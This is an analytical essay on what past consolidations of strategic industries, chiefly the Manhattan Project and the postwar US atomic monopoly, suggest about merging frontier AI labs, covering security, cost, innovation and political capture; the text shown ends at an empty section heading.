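# Lessons from past consolidations of strategic industries for merging AI labs

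## What counts as consolidation, and how to judge it by past cases

A consolidation puts the work of several organisations under fewer owners or a single leadership, by order, purchase, subsidy or agreement. Governments have often ordered or encouraged consolidation in industries they regard as strategic, meaning vital to military or economic power. They did so with the atomic bomb and spaceflight, and more loosely with airliners, computer chips and weapons. Since 2023, writers and officials have proposed consolidating the leading Western developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Judging by the earlier consolidations, what should we expect if those companies merged?

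The companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western ones. To train a model, a lab runs a huge amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, step by step until its answers improve. A trained model consists only of these weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. Training also requires compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Much of the underlying mathematics is public. According to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, the innovation now lies in refining data, weights and optimisation, and the race also depends on access to chips.

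A merger could pool some or all of the labs' staff, compute, model weights and research secrets. Two labs could share a data centre but hide their methods from each other. They could also exchange research secrets, including hard-won knowledge of what does not work, and still train separate models. How much they pool matters at least as much as whether anyone calls the result a merger.

Many of the proposals anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, and give the government the leading role. A national project is a single AI programme, directed or owned by a government, that absorbs labs or their compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (quotation marks in the original). *AI Governance to Avoid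 Extinction* (2025) uses the term "national project" more loosely, for a project that centralises all domestic frontier development, backs one favoured developer, or takes some other form.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, uses a stricter test: the government leads a project only if it decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. The study lists five forms such a project could take: a consortium of several labs, a government laboratory, the nationalisation of one private lab partway through, a contract with one company, and legal compulsion of one company. Only the consortium has to bring rivals together, so a good deal of what people call a Manhattan Project for AI might merge no competitors.

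### Five cases of different kinds

| Case | Who decided | Who owned the result | Who bought it | What went into the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | President Roosevelt, in secret | The US government | The US government | Scientists, industrial contractors, materials and new plants |
| Apollo | President Kennedy and Congress | The US government | NASA, the civilian space agency | Public money and technical direction |
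| Airbus | The French and West German governments at first, with their aircraft makers | The partner companies, some of them state-owned | Airlines | Design, factory work and sales, with state loans behind them |
| SEMATECH | American chipmakers, with Congress paying part | The consortium, which passed its methods to members | Nobody; members used the methods in their own factories | Research on how to manufacture chips |
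| US defence mergers | The companies, with the Defense Department's encouragement | The merged companies' shareholders | The Defense Department, often as the only customer | Whole companies, with their staff, factories and contracts |

Past consolidations took different forms. The Manhattan Project was a wartime state monopoly, and Apollo was a state programme that worked through contractors. Airbus began as a joint venture backed by several governments, and its partners remained separate companies for three decades. SEMATECH was a research consortium, in which rival firms share some research but still compete on products. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described 14 chipmakers and the Defense Department working with roughly $200 million a year, half from the companies and half from public funds. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* notes that the consortium's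 charter barred it from making chips for commercial sale.

Only the defence mergers joined established competitors outright. They reduced the number of prime contractors, the firms that hold the main contract with the government and hire the subcontractors. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of these firms in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5. These mergers are the closest precedent in form for merging, say, OpenAI with Anthropic, though advocates usually cite other cases. The Manhattan Project had no competitors to merge, because there was no atomic bomb industry in 1942.

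The column on buyers matters because a sole or dominant customer can hold down a supplier's price. Economists call this buyer power. Carril and Duggan (2018) infer in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* that buyer power restrained the defence firms after their mergers. An airliner maker that sells to dozens of airlines has no such customer, nor does an AI lab that sells to the public.

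### Four outcomes and their measures

Whether a consolidation worked depends on which outcomes it is judged by. Martin and Halina observed in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb programme counts as a straightforward success only if the sole test is whether it produced the bomb. Four outcomes matter for AI labs, and a consolidation can do well on one and badly on another.

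Security is the ability to keep results from people who should not have them. It can be judged by known leaks and by how long rivals took to catch up, but both can mislead. A rival may catch up by its own efforts, and a secret may hold because nobody competent tried to steal it. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, attributes the Axis powers' ignorance of the bomb largely to their weak intelligence-gathering inside the United States, and notes that Soviet spies deeply penetrated the same project. The classic precaution is compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the secret information the job requires but also prevents people from correcting work they cannot see.

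The obvious measure for cost is the overrun, but its size depends on which original estimate is used. Wellerstein compares the Manhattan Project's final cost of $2 billion with an early guess of $400 million, a fivefold overrun. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares $2.2 billion with an original estimate of about $148 million, a fifteenfold overrun, although that estimate covered a shorter period. The measured size of a programme also depends on what is counted. The same report puts Apollo's peak spending at 0.4% of American GDP, while Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses about 0.8% because it counts all of NASA.

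Contract terms are also part of the evidence on cost. The supplier bears any overrun under a fixed-price contract, whereas the buyer bears it under a cost-plus contract, which repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Carril and Duggan therefore look at how much money the Pentagon awarded without competition or on a single bid, at the shift from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, and separately at what large weapon systems ended up costing. The distinction matters because terms can worsen while prices stay the same. The Department of Defense, though worried about consolidation, concedes that studies have found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices.

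Innovation is harder to measure. Patents and citations are the usual proxy, but the result depends heavily on which citations are counted. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that the big defence contractors in 2019 were 15% less innovative than their peers if citations of their own patents are included, and 40% less if they are excluded. Published patents reveal very little about a secret programme, so the better evidence there is whether work on rival technical approaches continued. A single owner can fund parallel approaches, meaning several technical routes to the same goal at once, when nobody knows which will work, as the Manhattan Project did when it built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. But a single owner can also stop funding them. Where competitors remain, one may take up an idea that another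 rejects, and a merger removes that second chance whatever the new owner intends.

The last outcome is political capture, in which those who depend on a programme for income shape the decisions of the officials meant to direct it. One sign is a programme that outlives its purpose. This proves little by itself, since an organisation may find a new task worth doing. It matters more who chose that task and whether anyone outside the programme could have refused it. Another sign is an overseer that relies on the organisation it oversees for information, expertise or its staff's future jobs.

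### The limits of arguing from cases

People tend to remember the projects that succeeded. Wellerstein found that almost every week somebody somewhere called for a new Manhattan Project, whether for solar power, cybersecurity or even nutritional supplements, and that the phrase began to spread only after the Soviet Union fell. Few people call for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the American body that backed large energy projects after the oil shocks and closed in 1986. Martin and Halina object that people who use famous analogies like these rely on the authority of a past success without showing that the comparison is justified. They suggest the electrical grid as a better analogy for AI, because it was built piecemeal by private owners and regulated later. Writers can also choose the success that suits them. An essay in Lawfare calls for an AI programme modelled on Apollo and rejects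 the closed, secretive Manhattan Project as a model.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows that studying only successes can badly mislead. Scholars had seen that several fast-growing economies, among them Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all kept their trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, those with more repression tended to grow faster, and repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly slower. Governments had repressed labour just as often in countries that stagnated. Concluding from the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone that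 central direction produces breakthroughs is the same inference, drawn from fewer cases.

The Congressional Research Service offers a partial remedy by comparing those two programmes with a disappointing one, the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil shock. In 2008 dollars, the energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, compared with $22 billion for the bomb and $98 billion for Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 it cost about $7 billion a year, as much as Apollo's average, so money cannot fully explain the different results. The Congressional Research Service points instead to the programmes' goals and customers. The two successes each had a single, clear goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had muddled goals and was meant for the private market. Including a failure makes these differences visible, but three cases cannot prove that they were decisive.

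Choosing different precedents can change the answer just as much. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counted how many of 35 American innovations came from projects it classed as government-led. The share was 78% among very expensive projects, 40% among general-purpose technologies, and 23% among past advances in AI. An advanced AI system could belong to all three groups. After seeing these figures, the study's 11 forecasters and policy experts put the chance of a government-led project building the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold at 34% on average, with a range of uncertainty from 11% to 61%. Their estimates had changed little from those they gave before seeing the data.

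The choice of case matters even within one war. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, complain that people usually cite the Manhattan Project and overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that started the fission work and then handed it to the Army. The agency awarded more than 2,500 contracts to universities and firms, on problems from radar to penicillin. It directed a great deal of research centrally without merging any of the institutions that did it. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of its history comes from people who ran it and had their own policies to promote.

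It is also hard to know what would have happened without a consolidation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that scholars in this field acknowledge this problem and two others: the sample is often a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, faced the same problem when it assessed the SEMATECH consortium, which was still operating. American chipmakers had stopped losing market share, but GAO wrote in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* that it was unclear how much of the credit belonged to SEMATECH. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) added that nobody could be certain of repeating the result elsewhere.

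Other things changed at the same time, too. The United States and Japan signed an agreement on the chip trade in 1986, a year before SEMATECH began. The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, which silenced objections to its budget. The defence mergers are even harder to judge, because falling budgets helped to cause them. The Department of Defense cites a study that found mergers and acquisitions worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when American defence spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year when it grew after the attacks of September 2001. If the merged firms then designed fewer new aircraft, one has to ask how many they would have designed as separate firms on the same reduced budget.

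Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful when the two technologies differ greatly, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Five such different cases cannot show how often consolidations succeed, but they can reveal the steps by which a change of ownership or control led to a leak, a higher bill or an abandoned line of research. One can then check whether each step has a counterpart in AI. For example, buyer power may well have kept weapons prices down after the mergers, but it depends on a dominant buyer, so the first thing to establish about a merged AI lab is who its customers would be.

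## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. These bombs get their energy from fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. In July 1945 the project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and in August American aircraft dropped two on Japan. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the years between the discovery of fission and the bomb into about half a year with no serious American government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment, which began when the Army took charge.

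### From committees to the Army

President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The committee achieved little. The government spent $15 million on the subject in the three years before September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

In 1941 British scientists summarised their work on a uranium bomb in the MAUD report and sent Washington a copy. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of the results months later, after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Scattered effort therefore explains only part of the early delay, because the Americans already had a central committee and its chairman held up the report.

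The research took place at universities across the country. *Groves takes command* says that by September 1942 the difficulty of studying weapons in so many places had shown the need for a single laboratory. Factories were needed even more urgently. Vannevar Bush, who headed the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development, asked Roosevelt to give the large-scale work to the military. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history from the Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI), the Army established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and named it after the location of its headquarters.

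The transfer did not help at first. Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between Bush's civilian committee and the officers, and the Nuclear Museum notes that this made it harder to get priority for scarce materials. The district's first head, James Marshall, delayed choosing a production site, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the project's plants. On 17 September the Army gave charge of the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had just overseen building the Pentagon. Within two days, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he had moved to acquire a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating.

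Groves had unusual control over the project. He alone knew all of it, and he set its pace and priorities. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. According to the Nuclear Museum, his own intelligence and surveillance organisations reported directly to him, outside normal military channels. Yet he kept a small office in Washington, did most business by telephone or in person, and left his subordinates to run their own parts of the work. His biographer Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, attributes much of the success to the Army Corps of Engineers, whose officers were used to very large jobs. Groves had just supervised more than $8 billion of Army construction, four times what the bomb would cost. A newly created agency would not have such an experienced organisation to draw on.

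The project came closest to a true merger in its dealings with Britain. The British lacked the resources to build a bomb while fighting for survival, so they reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every facility, according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without the British. For two years the Americans had considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium split. The British told them that a bomb needed fast neutrons. The Americans in turn corrected a British measurement of graphite, a material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. German scientists made the same mistake about graphite and never discovered it. The allies could correct each other because they had first worked separately and then shared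 what they knew.

### Three sites and their contractors

A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction, and the project knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate it by its slightly lower weight, a process called enrichment. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor can make it from ordinary uranium, and chemists can then extract it. The project divided the work among three main sites. Their shares of the total cost come from Ord's breakdown.

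| Site | Work | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium in several large plants; a trial reactor for plutonium | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | 4% |

The remaining 16% went on research elsewhere, special materials, heavy water plants, overheads and the bomber force.

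Groves brought in industry by contract. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) lists DuPont, Union Carbide, General Electric, Chrysler, Westinghouse and Tennessee Eastman among the participants. They remained separate companies, and Groves unified the direction of their work only for this project.

DuPont's job at Hanford shows how much the contractors had to take on trust. Its engineers designed and built the plutonium plant while scientists were still working out the chemistry. When construction started, researchers at the University of Chicago were studying twelve ways to extract the plutonium. Scientists there had told Groves when he visited in October 1942 that their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was accurate to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and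 a thousand guests.

Building before the research was complete saved time but wasted some work. In one new factory, workers had almost finished installing machines to make barriers for uranium enrichment when Groves decided that another design was better. They then replaced the machines. Norris warns against using this approach generally, because congressional committees later blamed it for billions of dollars wasted on defective planes, missiles and tanks.

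### Cost and workforce

Bush had made the early guess of $400 million, a fifth of the final cost. Published totals differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, while the Congressional Research Service includes spending up to 1946. The British had underestimated by a much larger factor than Bush. Their MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost over forty times that. About two thirds of the project's total spending went on construction.

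At its peak the project took about 0.4% of American GDP and 1% of federal spending. People now use the GDP share as a yardstick for AI budgets. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

Employment peaked in June 1944 at about 125,000, or nearly one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around half a million worked on the project at some point. Scientists were a small part of this workforce, perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 people, and research accounted for about 8% of the cost. Scientists were more important than these figures suggest, because a government could hire more builders but could not produce more first-rate physicists within a few years. The United States already had many, partly because Hitler had driven large numbers out of Europe.

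Officials usually have to justify a growing budget to someone who can refuse it, but hardly anyone was in a position to object to this overrun. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy, and the first money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. Wellerstein recounts that members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman, got no answers. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", though they still knew almost nothing about the project.

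### Rival routes under one command

In the spring of 1942, five ways of making fissile material looked equally promising. James Conant, who helped Bush oversee the work, warned him that if they dropped some of these methods, they might unknowingly keep a slower one. Groves agreed, saying that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

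Oak Ridge therefore got two enormous enrichment plants, code-named Y-12 and K-25. Y-12 used magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. K-25 pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Hanford's plutonium was a backup for both. At Los Alamos, most of the designers worked on a "gun" that would fire one piece of fissile material into another. A small group studied implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium crush it. An even smaller group worked on a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

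By the spring of 1944, neither enrichment plant was producing sufficiently enriched uranium, and the project had missed every early delivery date. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements through July gave the same result. Lenfle points out that the project now had no bomb design that would work with plutonium and no workable fissile material for the gun design.

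Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion. By then the uranium gun had become a fairly routine engineering job and needed fewer people. He kept the plutonium gun as an option in case the measurements were wrong, and told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to it without losing more than a month's work. Implosion required almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved before, and the design was settled only around the end of February 1945. The project tested an implosion bomb in July.

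Thermal diffusion, a process that uses a temperature difference, helped rescue the uranium route. Oppenheimer suggested it in June 1944, when the physicist Philip Abelson was developing it for the Navy. It could never enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but it could enrich it slightly and give the other plants a better starting material. Groves hired the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The new plant cost about 1% of the project's total. From early 1945 the formerly competing processes began to work in series, and in the final arrangement uranium went from the thermal diffusion plant to K-25 and then to Y-12.

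Earlier writers had treated parallel approaches mainly as a way to postpone choosing a winner. Lenfle's study shows that managers can also add a route late, move people between routes, or join routes together. Joining them was easy here because all the plants made the same product at different concentrations, but it also required someone who could see and direct every route. Three rival companies might have been slower to turn their plants into stages of a single process, so this is strong evidence for a single command.

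Groves kept an impressive number of options open, but the project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion at the start. It was available when he needed it in 1944 because the Navy, which was outside his command, had kept working on it. The leaders also gave up on the centrifuge, which separates the atoms by spinning uranium gas, and no other organisation developed it in time. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor innovations, and Ord reports that it became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

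Developing both bomb materials as insurance was also expensive. Uranium-235 bombs cost about three times as much to develop and produce as plutonium bombs, and the project made fewer of them. Nobody could have known in 1942 which material would be cheaper.

### The arithmetic of parallel routes

A simple formula shows why Groves paid for so many routes. Suppose there are n of them, each with a probability p of success, and that they are independent, so the failure of one is no evidence about the rest. A single route fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

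1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each route has an even chance of working, one route gives a 50% chance of success, two give 75%, three give 87.5% and four give about 94%. Each added route raises the chance by half as much as the one before. Economists at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that there was rarely much to gain beyond three or four parallel attempts. But long shots justify more routes, provided that success is worth the money. If each route has only a 10% chance, four give just 34%, and the tenth still adds almost four percentage points.

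The bomb programme's routes were not independent. All of them needed natural uranium and drew on the same small supply of physicists, and both materials ended up in the same laboratory. At first both also relied on the gun design. Suppose there is a probability c that some shared fault defeats every route at once. The probability of success falls to

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

If four independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94%. A 20% risk of a fault that affects all of them lowers this to 75%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 80%. The error about slow neutrons was a fault of this kind. It would have ruined a uranium bomb whichever plant had enriched the uranium, and a separate programme in Britain corrected it.

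The formula can also understate the chance of success, because it assumes that each route either succeeds or fails on its own. By that standard all the enrichment methods were failing in the spring of 1944, yet together they produced enough uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Knowledge and people also moved between the routes. Bringing rival efforts under one command therefore raises the chance of success by letting them help one another, but lowers it by exposing them all to the same mistaken assumption.

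### Compartmentalisation and its price

Most of the people at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were helping to make. Under Groves's system of compartmentalisation, they could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. At Los Alamos, according to OSTI, military police guarded the entrances, and badge colours showed who was senior staff. Norris considers the system useful for management as well as security, because it kept people focused on their own work.

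Compartmentalization also caused problems. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that scientists who cannot see each other's results repeat work, and that officials make bad decisions when somebody withholds a relevant fact. The scientists at Los Alamos rebelled, and Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where the staff could discuss the whole laboratory's work. Groves accepted it, mainly for morale. The project relaxed its rule at the laboratory with the hardest scientific problems, which suggests that strict compartmentalization would have hindered the work there too much.

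Secrecy also limited outside checks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. After further calculations, the group correctly concluded that it could not, but nobody outside the project could review the work. Ord is still uneasy about how much depended on these calculations, because Los Alamos scientists later made a serious error in a related one. The hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954 exploded with three times the predicted force.

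Germany and Japan learned little about the project, but their spying was so weak that this is poor evidence that Groves's precautions worked. The project had more than 1,500 leaks, according to its official history, as cited in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood 2014). Some of the most useful secrecy probably came before the Army was involved. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is uncertain whether withholding Fermi's result made a difference, because Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, which the Germans apparently overlooked.

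A lack of publications could itself be a clue to secret work. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of well-known American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Soviet espionage

Spies gave the Soviet Union substantial information about atomic research, although the project's internal historians wrote in 1944 that quick action had prevented this. In September 1941, a year before Groves's appointment, John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. They had dismissed this route because they had wrongly concluded that reactors needed enriched uranium, so a few sentences were enough to reopen it.

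The most damaging leaks came from inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, was already spying for the Soviet Union when he arrived with the British scientists in 1944. He worked on implosion and gave detailed designs of the bomb to a courier. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate still in his teens, visited the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944 and then gave a Soviet contact a report on the science behind implosion. He later admitted this, but according to the Nuclear Museum he was never charged. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, leaked a description of the explosive lenses that focused the blast inward.

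Compartmentalisation could limit how much each person knew, but it could do little against these spies, because their own jobs gave them access to much of what they passed on. Watching for bribes would not have caught many of them either, because Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money. They found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world, at a time when the Soviet Union was an American ally. The project's leaders may never have known the full extent of the spying. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that declassified documents revealed a fourth spy there, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

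The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which was similar to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. According to Ord, historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb are Ord's main source, favours two, chiefly because Soviet scientists heard about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. If that range is right, the Soviet test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, and the spies shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third. Nobody can check such an estimate, but it suggests that better security would have extended the lead by a limited amount.

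The United States itself revealed some of the most valuable information. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on a weapon that might prove impossible, and the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt. On 12 August 1945 the American government also published the Smyth Report, an account of the project that covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk after the war and wanted to set clear limits on what they could say. The second edition omitted a sentence from the first about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

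### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany". But in 1942, the year the American effort began in earnest, Germany gave up any serious attempt to build a bomb. Critics therefore argue that the main effect of the race was to bring nuclear weapons into the world earlier. A peacetime government might not have spent so much on an uncertain weapon, and the Soviet Union would have had no American designs to steal. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

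One counterargument is that nobody in Washington could have known this in 1942. Germans had discovered fission, and their government had started a secret nuclear project by the end of April 1939. In April 1942, German scientists showed that a reactor could multiply neutrons, three months before the Americans did. Germany also had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to make sure Hitler did not have the only atomic weapons.

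This defence is convincing for 1942, but less so for later years. The Allies went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian heavy water plant, yet they did surprisingly little to find out how far the Germans had got. Without this knowledge, some American scientists came to fear by mid-1943 that Germany would poison food supplies with radioactive material, and this led them to begin theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. They dropped it after deciding that such a German attack was unlikely.

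In 1944 ALSOS, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, dispelled the fear of a German bomb, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had come with the British, left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The planners had already begun to see the bomb as something to use, and Japan as the target. Wellerstein blames this shift partly on secrecy, because fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb. When Chicago scientists tried to open a discussion about that policy in 1945, nobody in power took them seriously. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, arguing that the government had spent $2 billion and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

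## The atomic monopoly in peacetime, 1946 to 1974

When Japan surrendered, the US Army controlled the world's only atomic bomb factories, and Congress had to decide who would run them in peacetime. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed Army control, and they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington to lobby for civilian control. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and one of the main trade union federations among their allies. President Truman signed Senator Brien McMahon's bill for civilian control on 1 August 1946.

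### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the programme to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A military liaison committee could appeal against the Commission's decisions, ultimately to the president. The Commission needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, to make bombs. Under Truman, it held nearly all the finished bombs. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held almost all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward, but still needed the president's authority to use them.

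State ownership was nearly complete. No private person could own fissile material, or a plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Congress revoked every patent on inventions that were useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and promised compensation. Yet Congress also listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the Act's aims, and told the Commission to refuse licences that might foster a monopoly.

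Congress made information about atomic energy secret by default, whereas other information is normally public until an official classifies it. The law defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release. Physics World's review of *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, quotes his point that the law could be read to mean that such information is "born secret", whoever thinks of it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

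Nobody knows how far the government could have enforced this against outsiders. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance or access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether something Morland could work out for himself was really a secret.

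### Britain's exclusion

Britain had merged its bomb effort into the American one under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The two governments agreed to share research fully, but the design of large plants only as far as the wartime project required. Neither would use the bomb without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what Britain would get from the industrial uses of atomic energy after the war. He improved these terms in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, where Roosevelt promised that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

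According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the Hyde Park paper, and he died seven months later. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, the International Churchill Society (2013) reports, so it passed the 1946 Act without knowing what the president had promised. The Act banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards against atomic weapons were working. Only a later treaty, or a later agreement approved by Congress, could override the Act. The wartime agreements predated it and were neither treaties nor approved by Congress.

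News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada also hardened opinion when it broke in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress. A section of the bill called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

Britain was already losing the argument over atomic cooperation before the Act passed. In November 1945 Truman had signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, and the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, Truman replied that he had understood these words to cover only basic science. American officials also hesitated to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson. Attlee answered that Britain had voluntarily given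 up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. His claim was only partly fair, because Britain could not have built the necessary plants in wartime.

Britain's best bargaining chip was uranium. Under a July 1946 arrangement, Britain received half of all new ore, and stocks piled up in Britain while American plants ran short. In January 1948 the British let the United States have most of the ore and gave up their veto over the use of the bomb. In return they got information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs as a spy in 1950 ended any small chance of a joint programme.

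In January 1947 the British cabinet's inner circle secretly decided to build its own bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952 and reached a lasting nuclear agreement with the United States only in 1958. The exclusion made Britain spend years duplicating work but did not keep it from the bomb, because British scientists had worked throughout the Manhattan Project and still had the knowledge they gained there.

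Like Britain, any junior partner in a merged project contributes first and depends on later governments for its reward. Roosevelt's promise lapsed after his death because he had asked nobody else to keep it. Approval by Congress would have helped, although a later Congress could still have changed the law. Britain gained more from the uranium, which the Americans needed and did not control, than from the Hyde Park paper.

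### A second weapons laboratory

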